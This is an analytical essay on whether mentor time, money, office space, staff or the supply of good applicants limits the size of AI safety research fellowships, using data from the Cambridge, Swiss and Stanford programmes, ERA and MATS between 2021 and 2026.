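# Mentor time as a limit on the size of AI safety fellowships

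## What decides how many fellows a programme can take

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term research programme, usually two or three months long, in which junior researchers carry out a project with guidance from experienced ones. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on the systems themselves and governance research on the laws and institutions around them. Fellowships are now a standard way into the field, and most accept only a minority of applicants. A common and plausible explanation is that senior researchers lack the time to guide more fellows, but a shortage of desks, money, staff or suitable applicants can also limit a programme's size.

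Fellows do the research, which at MATS takes 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. MATS takes about 120 fellows a round and doesn't require previous experience in AI safety, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. MATS explains in its guide for applicants that most fellows work on an independent project, which they define with their mentor in the early weeks and present as a poster at the end.

The mentor is an experienced researcher, usually with a job elsewhere, who guides the fellow on which question to ask, which method to try, and whether a result means anything. The amount of guidance varies a lot. When MATS surveyed its summer 2023 cohort (the group of fellows in one round), about half said their mentor discussed only the project's broad outline, and the other half said their mentor went into the details of implementation. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the Alignment Research Center,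 a small theoretical group in Berkeley that takes fellows through MATS, offers each of them at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon.

Research managers are the programme's own staff, who meet fellows regularly to discuss planning, progress and obstacles. They need not be experts in the subject. A research manager can notice that a fellow has spent three weeks on the wrong task, but may not be able to judge whether the fellow's proof is any good.

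### Five limits, and the smallest one wins

In economics, a binding constraint is whatever holds growth back when everything else is in good supply. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply the idea to countries that may or may not be short of skilled workers. They argue that looking at skilled workers alone can't show whether skills are the binding constraint, because skills bind only when they are scarcer than the other things an economy needs alongside them. The same applies to a fellowship, where the binding constraint is the one resource that, if increased, would let the programme take more fellows.

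Five resources could play that role:

- Mentor time. Divide the hours that mentors offer each week by the hours that one fellow needs.
- Desks and housing, for programmes that bring fellows together in one place.
- Money for stipends, travel, computing and rent.
- Staff, who read the applications, run the programme and manage the fellows.
- Applicants above the bar, meaning people whom a mentor would actually want.

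Each of these sets a limit on the number of fellows, and the cohort can be no larger than the lowest limit. A programme needs to count mentor time and applicants separately for each subject, because a specialist in export controls usually cannot supervise a project on the inner workings of neural networks.

In an invented example, a programme has six technical mentors and four governance mentors. Each mentor gives 3 hours a week, and each fellow needs 1.5. The programme has desks, money and staff for 25 fellows.

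| | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 6 | 4 |
| Mentor hours a week | 18 | 12 |
| Room for fellows | 12 | 8 |
| Applicants above the bar | 40 | 5 |
| Fellows admitted | 12 | 5 |

The cohort is 17 fellows, limited by mentor time on the technical side and by the number of good applicants on the governance side. The programme is therefore short of technical mentors but not governance mentors. A seventh technical mentor would add two fellows, while a fifth governance mentor would add none unless more good governance applicants applied. One more such applicant would add one fellow even without a new mentor. Extra money would go unspent. If fellows needed only one hour of mentoring a week, the existing mentors could take 18 technical fellows and the cohort would rise to 23. But if the programme had only 15 desks, none of these changes would add fellows unless it also found more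 desks.

Real programmes are more complicated. Money can buy desks and staff, and sometimes a senior researcher's time, so a shortage of any of these may result from a shortage of money. Adding up mentors' hours can also overstate capacity, because a mentor who offers 4 hours has room for only two of these fellows and the last hour goes unused. The bar for applicants also depends partly on the other limits. A mentor with two places and forty decent candidates can choose to consider only the best five, and may come to think of the other thirty-five as not good enough.

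### Why mentors may be scarce

The general case for a mentor shortage appears in a short discussion on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, from which many people enter AI safety. In *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, Berggren (2023) asked why such well-funded programmes could not mentor even some applicants who seemed qualified. He observed that graduate schools are about as selective and offer far more mentorship.

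Abby Hoskin replied that AI safety and AI governance are young fields with few established people. Interest had surged as the risks became easier to see, so newcomers outnumbered experts. People in the field also want the experts to do safety and governance work themselves, which leaves only part of their week for teaching. More money would help pay for more experienced staff, but Hoskin thought good people were hard to hire in a field this new.

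This argument is based on how young fields grow, and nobody in the thread measured anything. It also doesn't fully explain Berggren's puzzle. Universities hire professors partly to supervise students, whereas most fellowship mentors have jobs that reward other things. Mentors may therefore be scarce partly because of how the field employs its senior people, as well as because there are so few of them.

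Later figures support the claim about newcomers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) put the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. That is roughly two fellows a year for every full-time worker, although the counts come from different years and may define the field differently.

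The ratio looks worse than it is, because a fellowship is short. Suppose every one of those fellows needs 1.5 hours a week for 12 weeks. The total comes to between 36,000 and 45,000 hours a year, or less than an hour a week for each of the 1,100. If only one worker in five has the experience to mentor, the load on those 220 people rises to between three and four hours a week, all year round. So the headcount of the field does not by itself make mentors scarce. The share of people who are senior enough does, along with how many of them agree to help. (The one in five is a guess, for illustration.)

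Senior people have reasons to turn down mentoring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality drops, even where there is money for more. Interviewees also reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. If that holds for research too, senior people now get more done in an hour than they used to, so they give up more of their own work for each hour they spend mentoring.

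The interviews were mainly about jobs, which are a longer commitment than a summer fellowship. They also revealed that some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but their internal headcount rules didn't allow it. Zurek, who collected what people had published on talent in AI safety over about three years, warns that much of it comes from MATS and a few other sources. The number of posts that mention a shortage of senior people therefore overstates how many independent observers have seen one.

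Mentoring takes time from a mentor's own research but can also advance it, because a good fellow also acts as a research assistant. When MATS asked the mentors of its winter 2023–24 cohort how they had benefited, progress on their own projects was among the most common answers. But MATS was asking people who had already agreed to mentor, and those who expected the least benefit had presumably stayed away.

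The last reason mentors are scarce is that new ones take years to develop. A fellow who has finished one supervised project usually cannot supervise someone else's the following summer. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed found three months too short even to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close guidance. A larger cohort this year therefore increases demand for mentors immediately, but adds to the supply only some years later.

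The supply of mentors depends partly on how much experience a programme requires of them. SPAR, a part-time programme, accepts projects from junior graduate students and MATS fellows, provided the project is close to their own research. This gives it a far larger pool of mentors than a programme that accepts only established researchers, but its fellows presumably get less experienced guidance.

### Evidence that would tell the limits apart

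The most commonly quoted figure is the acceptance rate. When a reader of Berggren's thread asked for evidence that programmes were turning away qualified people, another reader said that the Centre for the Governance of AI was accepting about 5% of applicants and rejecting some who seemed really promising. Only the comment about promising applicants is relevant to the question, because an acceptance rate doesn't show whether the people rejected were qualified.

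The invented programme with 17 places accepts 5% of applicants if 340 people apply. If a popular podcast mentions it and applications double, it accepts 2.5%, even though its mentors, desks and budget are the same. The original 5% rate would also be the same whether the 323 people turned away were excellent or hopeless. Acceptance rates fall further when people apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people all apply to five programmes with 40 places each, every programme reports a rate of 4%, yet one person in five gets a place.

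Zurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but the rate alone doesn't explain why. At MATS in summer 2023, acceptance rates varied by mentor. The lowest was zero, for a mentor who had room for fellows but, MATS reported, received no applications that met the mentor's standards.

Better evidence starts with the applicants whom mentors wanted but could not take. MATS lets mentors rank the people they would accept, and MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats a ranking as a cleaner sign of quality than an offer, because cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of rankings. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 189 people ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

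A list of that length is good evidence that MATS as a whole did not run out of suitable applicants, even if mentors ranked some of the 63 only as reserves. It does not show what the limit was, because the data look the same whether a mentor has time for only two fellows or would take a third if there were a desk.

Separating those cases requires looking at mentors who offered time that the programme did not use. If able mentors are left without fellows, mentor time is not the limit. After the summer 2023 round, MATS staff said that only about two people had offered to mentor and not received support. That looks like strong evidence that mentors were scarce, but the rest of MATS's account of that summer complicates it. MATS called mentor time its main bottleneck but also said that it was short of funding and had a financial cap on the number of fellows. It allocated places to mentors up to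 the maximum that each had set.

Strictly, mentor time and money cannot both be the limit on the same place. If a mentor asked for four fellows and received two because the money had run out, money was the limit and some of the mentor's hours went unused, even though MATS had turned hardly any mentors away. The relevant figure is the number of places that mentors offered but the programme could not fund. A count of rejected mentors will miss most of these places.

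When a programme has the mentors, desks and money for more fellows but still has empty places, it has run out of applicants above its bar. Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for, including at least a few in governance, where she suspects that organisers struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. If she is right, a shortage of mentors cannot fully explain how many fellows programmes take, at least in governance.

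A programme with empty places may be short of staff to review applications, even if it appears to be short of talent. Zurek reports that some fellowships receive thousands of applications a round, so their reviewers can spend very little time on each and, when tired, may miss good people who could have filled those places.

The most convincing evidence would come from increasing one resource while the others stayed fixed. Santos and Hani list four signals of a binding constraint, taken from earlier work by Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, and one is that relaxing the constraint should lead to growth. If a programme doubles its office space and the cohort doubles with the same mentors, either desks were the limit or each fellow now gets half as much mentoring. Mentoring hours per fellow therefore matter as much as the size of the cohort. A successful programme tends to raise money, rent space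 and recruit mentors in the same year, which makes it impossible to tell which of these allowed the cohort to grow.

A high price is another of the four signals, but it is of little use here because mentors often give their time for reasons other than pay. A programme may therefore badly need hours that have no market price.

The remaining two tests are more promising. The first is whether people try to get around the shortage. A programme short of mentor time should be looking for ways to use less of it, for instance by hiring research managers. The second is whether those who need the least of the scarce resource do best. Economists call this the test of camels and hippos, because camels need little water and so live in deserts, where hippos can't. If mentor time is what generally limits fellowships, those that use little of it per fellow should be able to grow much larger than the rest.

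## The Cambridge, Swiss and Stanford summer programmes, 2021 to 2023

Several early AI safety fellowships covered existential risks in general, meaning anything that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, so a fellow working on AI might share an office with people studying pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Three of them, in Cambridge, Switzerland and Stanford, ran in the summer of 2022 with similar aims, but Cambridge had eight times as many applications as the Swiss programme. This makes them a rough natural experiment on what determines cohort size.

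The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) began in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge. Nandini Shiralkar founded its paid summer fellowship during the pandemic, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship*. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) also funded student research in the summer of 2021. Projects in SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* included a model of a bird flu outbreak in humans, a study of what people could eat if something blocked out the sun, and work on how China makes AI policy. Climate science and nuclear policy have had professors for decades, while AI safety had very few, so these programmes could look for mentors in fields that a programme devoted to AI could not.

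The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) also ran its first programme in 2021, and one of its funders considered the grant risky. Some advisers had agreed to take part, but CHERI still needed more. The funder later explained that "advisers" mainly meant mentors for the students. The funder was also unsure how many promising students at Swiss universities would choose CHERI over a competing programme, but said this worry eased when more interest than expected came from abroad. The remark about advisers is the most direct evidence that CHERI was ever short of mentors, but it dates from before the programme started, so the shortage may only reflect that CHERI was new.

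### Three programmes in one summer

In 2022 the three programmes compared as follows.

| | CERI | SERI | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 650 | about 325 | about 80 |
| Fellows | 24 | 33 | 21 |
| Acceptance rate | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Where fellows worked | together in Cambridge | 12 in person, 21 remotely | mostly remotely, with a week and a weekend together |

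The number of applicants did not determine the size of these cohorts. If CERI had accepted applicants at CHERI's rate, it would have had about 170 fellows.

The numbers of applicants above the bar are harder to compare, because each programme set its own bar. CHERI's founder, Naomi Nederlof, said that the programme chose some people who knew little about existential risk, since they had more to gain and were less likely to get a place elsewhere. CERI is very unlikely to have run out of good applicants, because it had 650 to choose from, but CHERI had only 80 and might have come close.

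A shortage of mentors could have kept each programme to twenty or thirty people, but so could a shortage of money, or the organisers' view of how many people they could look after. All three programmes also applied to the same funder, the American foundation Open Philanthropy, and that alone could have made their budgets and plans similar. CERI had received nearly $750,000 from it by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*, and Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $286,500 for CHERI's fellowship.

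SERI's figures are weak evidence that desks and housing limit cohort size. It had the largest cohort, and nearly two thirds of its fellows worked remotely. The remote fellows still needed mentors, but not rooms in California. If SERI had required everyone to come to Stanford, it might have had a much smaller cohort with the same mentors.

However, fellows benefited less from remote places. At the end of the summer, remote fellows felt comfortable asking a career favour of about four other participants, compared with about ten for those who had attended at least part of the programme in person. A programme that is short of desks therefore has a reason not to go fully remote.

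### What fellows thought of their mentors

These figures on career favours come from a survey that the three programmes ran jointly, with the same questions for all their fellows at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least once but only 20 completed all three rounds. To stay anonymous, fellows made up their own identifiers, and they named their programme only in the last round, which 50 completed. The organisers could match 29 of those 50 to an answer from the middle of the summer and 25 to one from the start. They discarded four sets of answers because two pairs of fellows had chosen the same identifier.

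Fellows rated their mentors' usefulness from 1 to 10, and the ratings fell into two clusters, one from fellows who found their mentors very useful and one from fellows who were less impressed. The scale's wording may partly explain this, because the lowest score was labelled "not very useful", which some fellows may have read as milder than a 1 normally implies. Almost everyone found their mentor pleasant to deal with.

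If the two humps are real, they matter for scarcity because a programme can have a mentor for every fellow and still be short of good mentors. Some fellows would then get real guidance while others had a mentor in name only, and the size of the cohort would not show this. The published results don't include the hours that mentors gave, so a low rating could mean that the mentor was too busy, or that the mentor gave plenty of time but knew little about the project.

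CHERI's fellows gave their mentors slightly lower ratings on average, for both usefulness and friendliness, although their answers varied a lot. Perfect scores on both came disproportionately from SERI and CERI. These results are consistent with CHERI having struggled to find suitable mentors, but its fellows also differed from the others in ways unrelated to mentoring. They began the summer less sure that they would work on existential risk, and four of them became much less sure by the end. At most 21 people answered, so the difference in mentor ratings could also be chance.

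The programmes differed more clearly in where project ideas came from. Nearly all the SERI fellows who answered credited themselves with less than half of their project idea, while most CERI fellows credited themselves with more than half. A mentor who supplies the idea will know the subject, but when the fellow supplies it, staff have to find someone who knows the subject and has time. If they can't, they may settle for someone who knows a bit less. So a shortage of mentors at CERI could have led to poor matches without reducing the number of fellows.

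CERI admitted fellows first, and its subject leads then looked for a suitable mentor for each one before the summer began. Researchers could register their interest, without any commitment, through the *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. CERI then sent them a list of fellows with similar interests, and the researchers could say whether they wanted to mentor any of those fellows. At MATS, by contrast, mentors choose their fellows from among the applicants.

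CERI paid its mentors £40 an hour. At 1.5 hours a week, the figure from the invented example, ten weeks of mentoring would have cost £600 per fellow. CERI also gave each fellow a £5,600 stipend and paid for travel, accommodation and food, so it could have doubled the mentors' rate without changing its budget much. A higher rate might not have attracted more mentors, though, since someone with a good salary and a research agenda may not be very interested in an extra £60 a week.

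Some of the mentors were researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who took on several fellows. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes a project in which Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney examined how companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA. Pálya returned the following year as a research manager for biosecurity, so a good fellow can evidently join the staff within a year, although training a new mentor may take years.

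### ERA in 2023: twenty places planned, thirty-one filled

In December 2022 the fellowship separated from CERI and became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), while CERI went back to being a student group. ERA wanted to concentrate on the fellowship, be free to run programmes elsewhere, and end the confusion between CERI, SERI, CHERI and at least two other groups with similar names. Access to mentors was not one of its reasons for separating, but ERA did use the announcement to look for mentors.

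The first selection round under the new name is the best evidence from Cambridge on what limits cohort size. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) reports 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. AI accounted for 294 applications, climate 100, biosecurity 96 and nuclear risk 51, with most of the rest in a miscellaneous category. ERA planned about 20 places, three or four in each subject, but accepted 31 people after interviewing 80.

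ERA says it received so many excellent applications that it opened the fellowship to remote candidates whom it could not otherwise host. It also referred some candidates to other programmes, so it probably still had people above its bar after filling 31 places. Reviewing was not an obvious obstacle either, since ERA sent out offers 16 days after the deadline even though more than half of the applications arrived in the last three days.

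ERA does mention hosting as a limit. It provided free accommodation in Cambridge that summer, and afterwards wondered whether to count fellows who already lived in the city as remote, which would free up places for people from elsewhere. The local fellows could still use the office sometimes. This idea makes sense if the programme is short of beds or desks, but not if it is short of mentor time, because a fellow who lives in Cambridge needs as much mentoring as one who comes from elsewhere.

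ERA also accepted the extra fellows before it knew who would mentor them. Its research managers then helped fellows without mentors refine their proposals and looked for someone suitable. If ERA had had a fixed amount of mentor time, just enough for the 20 fellows it had planned, then with 31 each fellow would have received about a third less, or eleven would have had no mentor. At 1.5 hours each, the eleven extra fellows needed 16.5 more hours of mentoring a week, which ERA expected to find. ERA divided the places between subjects according to the quality of the applications, and its account doesn't mention anyone counting the mentors available in each subject.

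This is fairly strong evidence against a fixed limit, but the original plan for 20 places may have included a guess about how many mentors would agree. The organisers had done this twice before, so they would have had some idea of how many researchers usually say yes, and may have planned cautiously. ERA could also draw on mentors from several fields, and climate researchers with a free hour a week are probably easier to find than AI safety researchers with one. The retrospective doesn't break down the eleven extra places by subject.

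The main unknown is how well ERA matched fellows with mentors. The cohort would still have numbered 31 if ERA had found ideal mentors for 20 fellows and merely willing ones for the other 11. ERA's staff estimated how many hours research managers spent on each fellow but gave no such figure for mentors. They reported that mentors varied in how available and involved they were, and that this probably affected how much fellows valued their research managers. Some fellows felt that parts of the programme were not very professional, and one of ERA's examples was that it had no standard way of approaching possible mentors. Most fellows found discussing the substance of their research considerably more valuable with a mentor than with a research manager, so a poor match was a real loss even for a fellow with an excellent research manager.

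In its theory of change, ERA was highly confident that the field needed more talent and that the fellowship could attract good applicants, but had only medium confidence that established researchers and policymakers would be willing to engage with fellows and mentor them. The same document lists five ways the programme could fail, including fellows learning too little or producing too little research, but a shortage of mentors is not among them. In its review of that summer's events, ERA expected outside speakers to have less time as more fellowships started up. The same might apply to mentors, but ERA was writing only about speakers.

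ERA does not name mentor time as the limit on the size of its cohort in any of these documents, and CHERI (2023) does not do so in its call for applications for that summer.

### Choosing subjects that suit the mentors

A programme can respond to a shortage of mentors in one subject by running projects in another. CHERI gave its 2023 fellows a shared office and free accommodation in Geneva, and it was especially keen on governance projects because it had close connections with policy organisations. The following year it became Pivotal Research, moved to London and offered experienced mentors in technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity (Pivotal Research, 2024). SERI instead narrowed its intake, and by 2025 it was accepting only Stanford students, each with weekly advice from a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry.

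ERA narrowed its focus to AI in 2024. When a former research manager asked why, ERA (2024) cited its partnerships with AI researchers at the university and the office building it shared with other AI safety projects, calling this an "ideal ecosystem" for finding mentors and research managers. It gave more weight to the success of its former AI fellows, who featured in four of the six alumni stories it had published.

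The former research manager was not convinced. Most of those institutions had been in Cambridge for years, so they could hardly explain a change between 2023 and 2024. The AI fellows had also been more numerous and more senior than the rest. Another former research manager, who had worked on climate change, thought London might be better for AI governance and that Cambridge's real strength was its mix of subjects. There had been only seven climate fellows, which makes any comparison of careers unreliable. But he accepted that junior people could find jobs more easily in AI than in some of the other fields, and on balance thought this favoured the switch.

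Access to mentors was thus one of ERA's reasons for choosing AI. Mentor availability can limit which subjects a programme offers, but ERA's choice doesn't show how many fellows it could have taken in the subjects it kept. Mentors may not need to be nearby, since ERA's mentors now advise fellows in a weekly call. They have come from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Google DeepMind, as well as from the university.

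The current programme lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Applicants answer essay questions. About a fifth of applicants get a first interview, and the most promising get a second. ERA still finds mentors only after making its final offers. It does not promise anyone a particular mentor, but ERA's *Join the Team* (2025) says the programme manager is responsible for ensuring that every fellow has an external mentor before the start date.

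ERA expects to take 30 to 35 fellows this time, with 8 to 12 in each of three streams: technical AI safety, AI governance, and the technical side of governance. It says the size of a stream may vary with the quality of the applicants, so the numbers still depend at least partly on who applies, as they did in 2023.

If each fellow in a cohort of 35 has a one-hour call every week, the programme needs 35 mentor hours a week. At CERI's old rate of £40 an hour, that would cost £14,000 for the whole round. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* (2025) records a grant of £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes and a conference. If ERA still pays mentors, their pay would be a very small part of the budget.

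The cohort has hardly grown since 2023, even though ERA no longer provides accommodation. ERA instead planned at least two rounds of the main fellowship for 2026 and added a separate eight-week fellowship on AI and biosecurity. More rounds would help a programme short of desks, because they make better use of an office that would otherwise be half empty. They could equally help a programme short of mentors, since a researcher who is too busy in July may have time in February.

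ERA comes closest to describing mentors as scarce in its latest call for applications, *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, where Reuben (2026) writes, "There are only a handful of mentors and organisations working on this mission". She gives this as a reason for running the fellowship, which is meant to bring more people into the field, and does not connect it with the number of places.

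## MATS from 2022 to 2026

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, whereas ERA does the reverse. Each mentor or small group of mentors leads a stream, and people apply to the streams whose research interests them, much as they would apply to PhD supervisors. MATS has generally not accepted fellows without a mentor, because its staff think a mentor's accumulated knowledge helps greatly to turn newcomers into strong, original researchers. They also think mentors are the best judges of who could help with their projects. Funding is another reason, since MATS's funders decide how much to give partly by how much they like the mentors.

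Under this policy, MATS can't admit more fellows than its mentors have places for, as ERA could in 2023. In at least one round, though, MATS ran out of money before it filled all those places.

For most of MATS's history, each stream also ran its own selection. MATS said it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one, and mentors set difficult tasks. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress. For winter 2023–24, he took 30 people into a month of training and kept 10 of them for the main programme. Other mentors interviewed applicants and sent MATS a ranked list. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how, in the summer 2024 round, MATS invited the top-ranked people and moved down the lists when someone declined, until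 it had filled its slots. The applicant who wrote it spent 31 hours on the process.

### From four fellows per mentor to almost one

| Round | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Acceptance rate for fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 | 5.7% |

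The first row comes from MATS's *Summer 2022* and the fourth from MATS's *Summer 2025*. The last row gives the numbers MATS announced before the round began. The two rounds missing between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025 had about 80 to 90 fellows each, according to MATS (2025). For winter 2023–24, MATS counted 20 mentors in its summary but listed 23 by name. Using 23 would make the ratio 2.7.

The acceptance rates aren't all calculated the same way. The summer 2025 rate includes everyone who started an application, and it rises to about 7% if it includes only people who finished every stage. For summer 2026, MATS shortened the first form to an hour or two. Completed applications then rose from 1,296 to 2,210, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, but some of that increase may be due to the shorter form.

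The number of mentors grew about sevenfold between summer 2023 and summer 2026, while the number of fellows only doubled. If a shortage of mentors had been the only limit on the cohort's size, and the new mentors had each been willing to take as many fellows as the old ones, the cohort would have reached 400.

Part of the explanation is that "mentor" now covers a wider range of commitments. In the largest stream in summer 2026, which MATS calls the megastream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some out before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Others can join as co-mentors, and two people who share one fellow count as two mentors. Some co-mentors do as much as the primary mentor, while others mainly attend meetings and comment.

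A few mentors with large groups also raised the early averages. Nanda had 10 of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, so the other mentors averaged fewer than three each. MATS also had a reason to spread fellows across more mentors. When it allocated places in 2023, it reasoned that giving a new mentor a first fellow could be worth more than giving an experienced mentor an eighth.

The new mentors may also have agreed because MATS asked for less of their time. Fellows in winter 2023–24 reported communicating with their mentor for an average of three hours a week (the median was two). With 63 fellows and 20 mentors, that is more than nine hours a week per mentor, although this counts a group meeting once for every fellow present. If fellows in 2026 received the same three hours, each mentor would spend under four hours a week.

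### Willing mentors, better mentors, or money

The supply of prospective mentors has grown faster than the number MATS accepts. In December 2023 Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and now runs it, said that it had turned away only about two would-be mentors that summer and could perhaps have done more to find others. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS took about half of them, assuming that all 57 mentors came from that group. In November 2025 Kidd said that MATS was accepting 27% of prospective mentors for its winter 2026 round, down from 100% in summer 2022.

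In 2023, a shortage of money limited the size of MATS more than a shortage of mentors did. MATS could not fund as many fellows in winter 2023–24 as its mentors wanted, so it cut the stipend from $40 an hour in the previous round to $30. It estimated that the lower rate made room for about 18 more people, more than a quarter of the cohort. Those 18 had mentors willing to take them, so money was the binding constraint on their places. The figure is MATS's own estimate of what would otherwise have happened, but it is the closest thing in its record to changing one resource while the others stayed fixed. Still, 95% of the mentors surveyed said that another fellow would take time from their own projects.

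MATS also found new mentors quickly that winter. Sixteen of the 23 mentors it listed had not mentored for it before. They were not necessarily new to the field, and some might otherwise have mentored for one of the two similar programmes that Constellation, a Berkeley office, was running at the same time.

In AI governance, however, willing mentors were hard to find. MATS approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, and one was interested. It tried again the following winter with little success, then contacted 25 people for the next two rounds and heard from seven more. Kidd said in 2024 that the number of available mentors, not money, was clearly the obstacle to that summer's plans. He thought other fellowships, including ERA, were already making good use of the governance researchers who had time, and that some people might not want to be associated with MATS's corner of the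 field.

By late 2025 MATS was accepting only 27% of the people who offered to mentor, so it can't have been short of volunteers overall. Kidd cited this figure as a sign of rising standards, which means the shortage was of mentors who met them. In a comment elsewhere, he called mentors a "scarce group" with a high barrier to entry and said that MATS rejects many very proficient researchers and engineers as fellows.

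But MATS considers more than ability when it chooses mentors. It wants a spread of research approaches, and it gives less weight to mentors who already have good ways of finding junior staff. After winter 2023–24 it decided to take fewer mentors who study the inner workings of neural networks, because 37% of fellows' talks had been on that subject. An excellent researcher in a crowded subject may therefore be turned down. The bar also depends on the budget. If MATS can pay for a certain number of fellows and ranks prospective mentors, it accepts mentors down the list until the places are filled. Kidd didn't break down the 73% when he quoted the figure, so it's unclear how many of them MATS would have taken with more money.

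MATS plans to spend more on each fellow, which suggests that money is less tight than it was. It told applicants that each fellow in summer 2026 would receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, it advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. For 120 fellows, the increase comes to about $1.9 million, enough to cover the summer stipend and computing budget for another 72 people, or somewhat fewer if it also had to cover their housing. If MATS were very short of money, it would probably have spent less on each fellow, as it did in 2023. However, MATS may need the higher stipend to compete with AI companies, and experiments on current models may cost more.

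It is harder to judge whether office space limits the size of MATS. In 2026 MATS moved from two rounds a year to three, which it described as a way to expand capacity. Three rounds of 120 fellows would mean 360 a year in the same offices but, as with ERA's extra rounds, the change could ease a shortage of either desks or mentors.

### How 2,203 applications became 126 offers

The most detailed account of a MATS selection is a set of 31 short analyses from May 2026, which MATS (2026) presents as groundwork for the autumn round. They are unsigned but almost certainly came from MATS or someone working for it, because their author had access to MATS's internal records and mentions a colleague named Sanyu, whom MATS lists as running its application process. Notes about saving facts to "project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did at least part of the work.

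In summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them for the first time in the program's history. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991 of 2,203, and then scored the rest. On the empirical track, for experimental work on AI systems, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%, with a discount for research experience far from the streams' subjects. This stage removed another 1,187 people. The remaining 804 went to the streams, which interviewed, tested or otherwise showed interest in 519 and ranked 189.

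| Track | Applied | Reached streams | Ranked | Offered a place | Ranked per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 1.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 2.1 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Everyone, counted once | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 1.5 |

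These figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicants could choose several tracks and were counted under each, so some of the 75 under theory may have been ranked for an empirical stream rather than a theory one. The table therefore can't show which subjects were short of mentors.

MATS designed the central screen to cut the pool to a size that streams could review. Applicants who passed it could apply to any number of streams. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports 1,059 people at this stage, more than the 804 in the table, and 82 of them applied to more than 20 streams. Its averages imply about 8,900 separate applications, or roughly 90 for each of 100 mentors. At ten minutes per application (a guess), each mentor would spend 15 hours reading, enough time to give one fellow an hour and a half a week for ten weeks.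 Without the screen, there might have been nearly twice as many applications, although weaker applicants tend to apply to fewer streams.

The screen also removed some people whom mentors would have wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 people in Nanda's training programme failed the screen, and that streams ranked 57% of them anyway. Most of those ranked came through Nanda's separate process, in which he could watch them work. They were hardly typical of the 1,187 people removed at that stage, but they show that a mentor may want someone who scored low on paper.

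The figure of 189 is probably an underestimate of the number of suitable applicants, because mentors ranked only people who had passed the screen, and a mentor with two places has little reason to rank a tenth person. About a quarter of applicants had applied before, and streams ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*. Evidently, some of the people MATS rejects become suitable later or were already suitable when they were rejected.

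However, the 1.5 ranked applicants per offer overstate how many good people MATS left without a place. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* records that only 108 people had accepted by the time of the analysis, so MATS needed about a dozen more to reach 120. The overall ratio also hides differences between streams. One stream could rank ten people for two places while another ranked only one person for three places, and the overall ratio would look high even though two places stayed empty.

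A mentor's ranking also doesn't reliably pick out the best fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' application data with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds, each with fewer than 70 fellows. All of these fellows had already passed selection, which makes any link look weaker, but the result still suggests that choosing between good applicants is largely guesswork. Many of the 63 people on the waiting list would probably have done about as well as those who got in.

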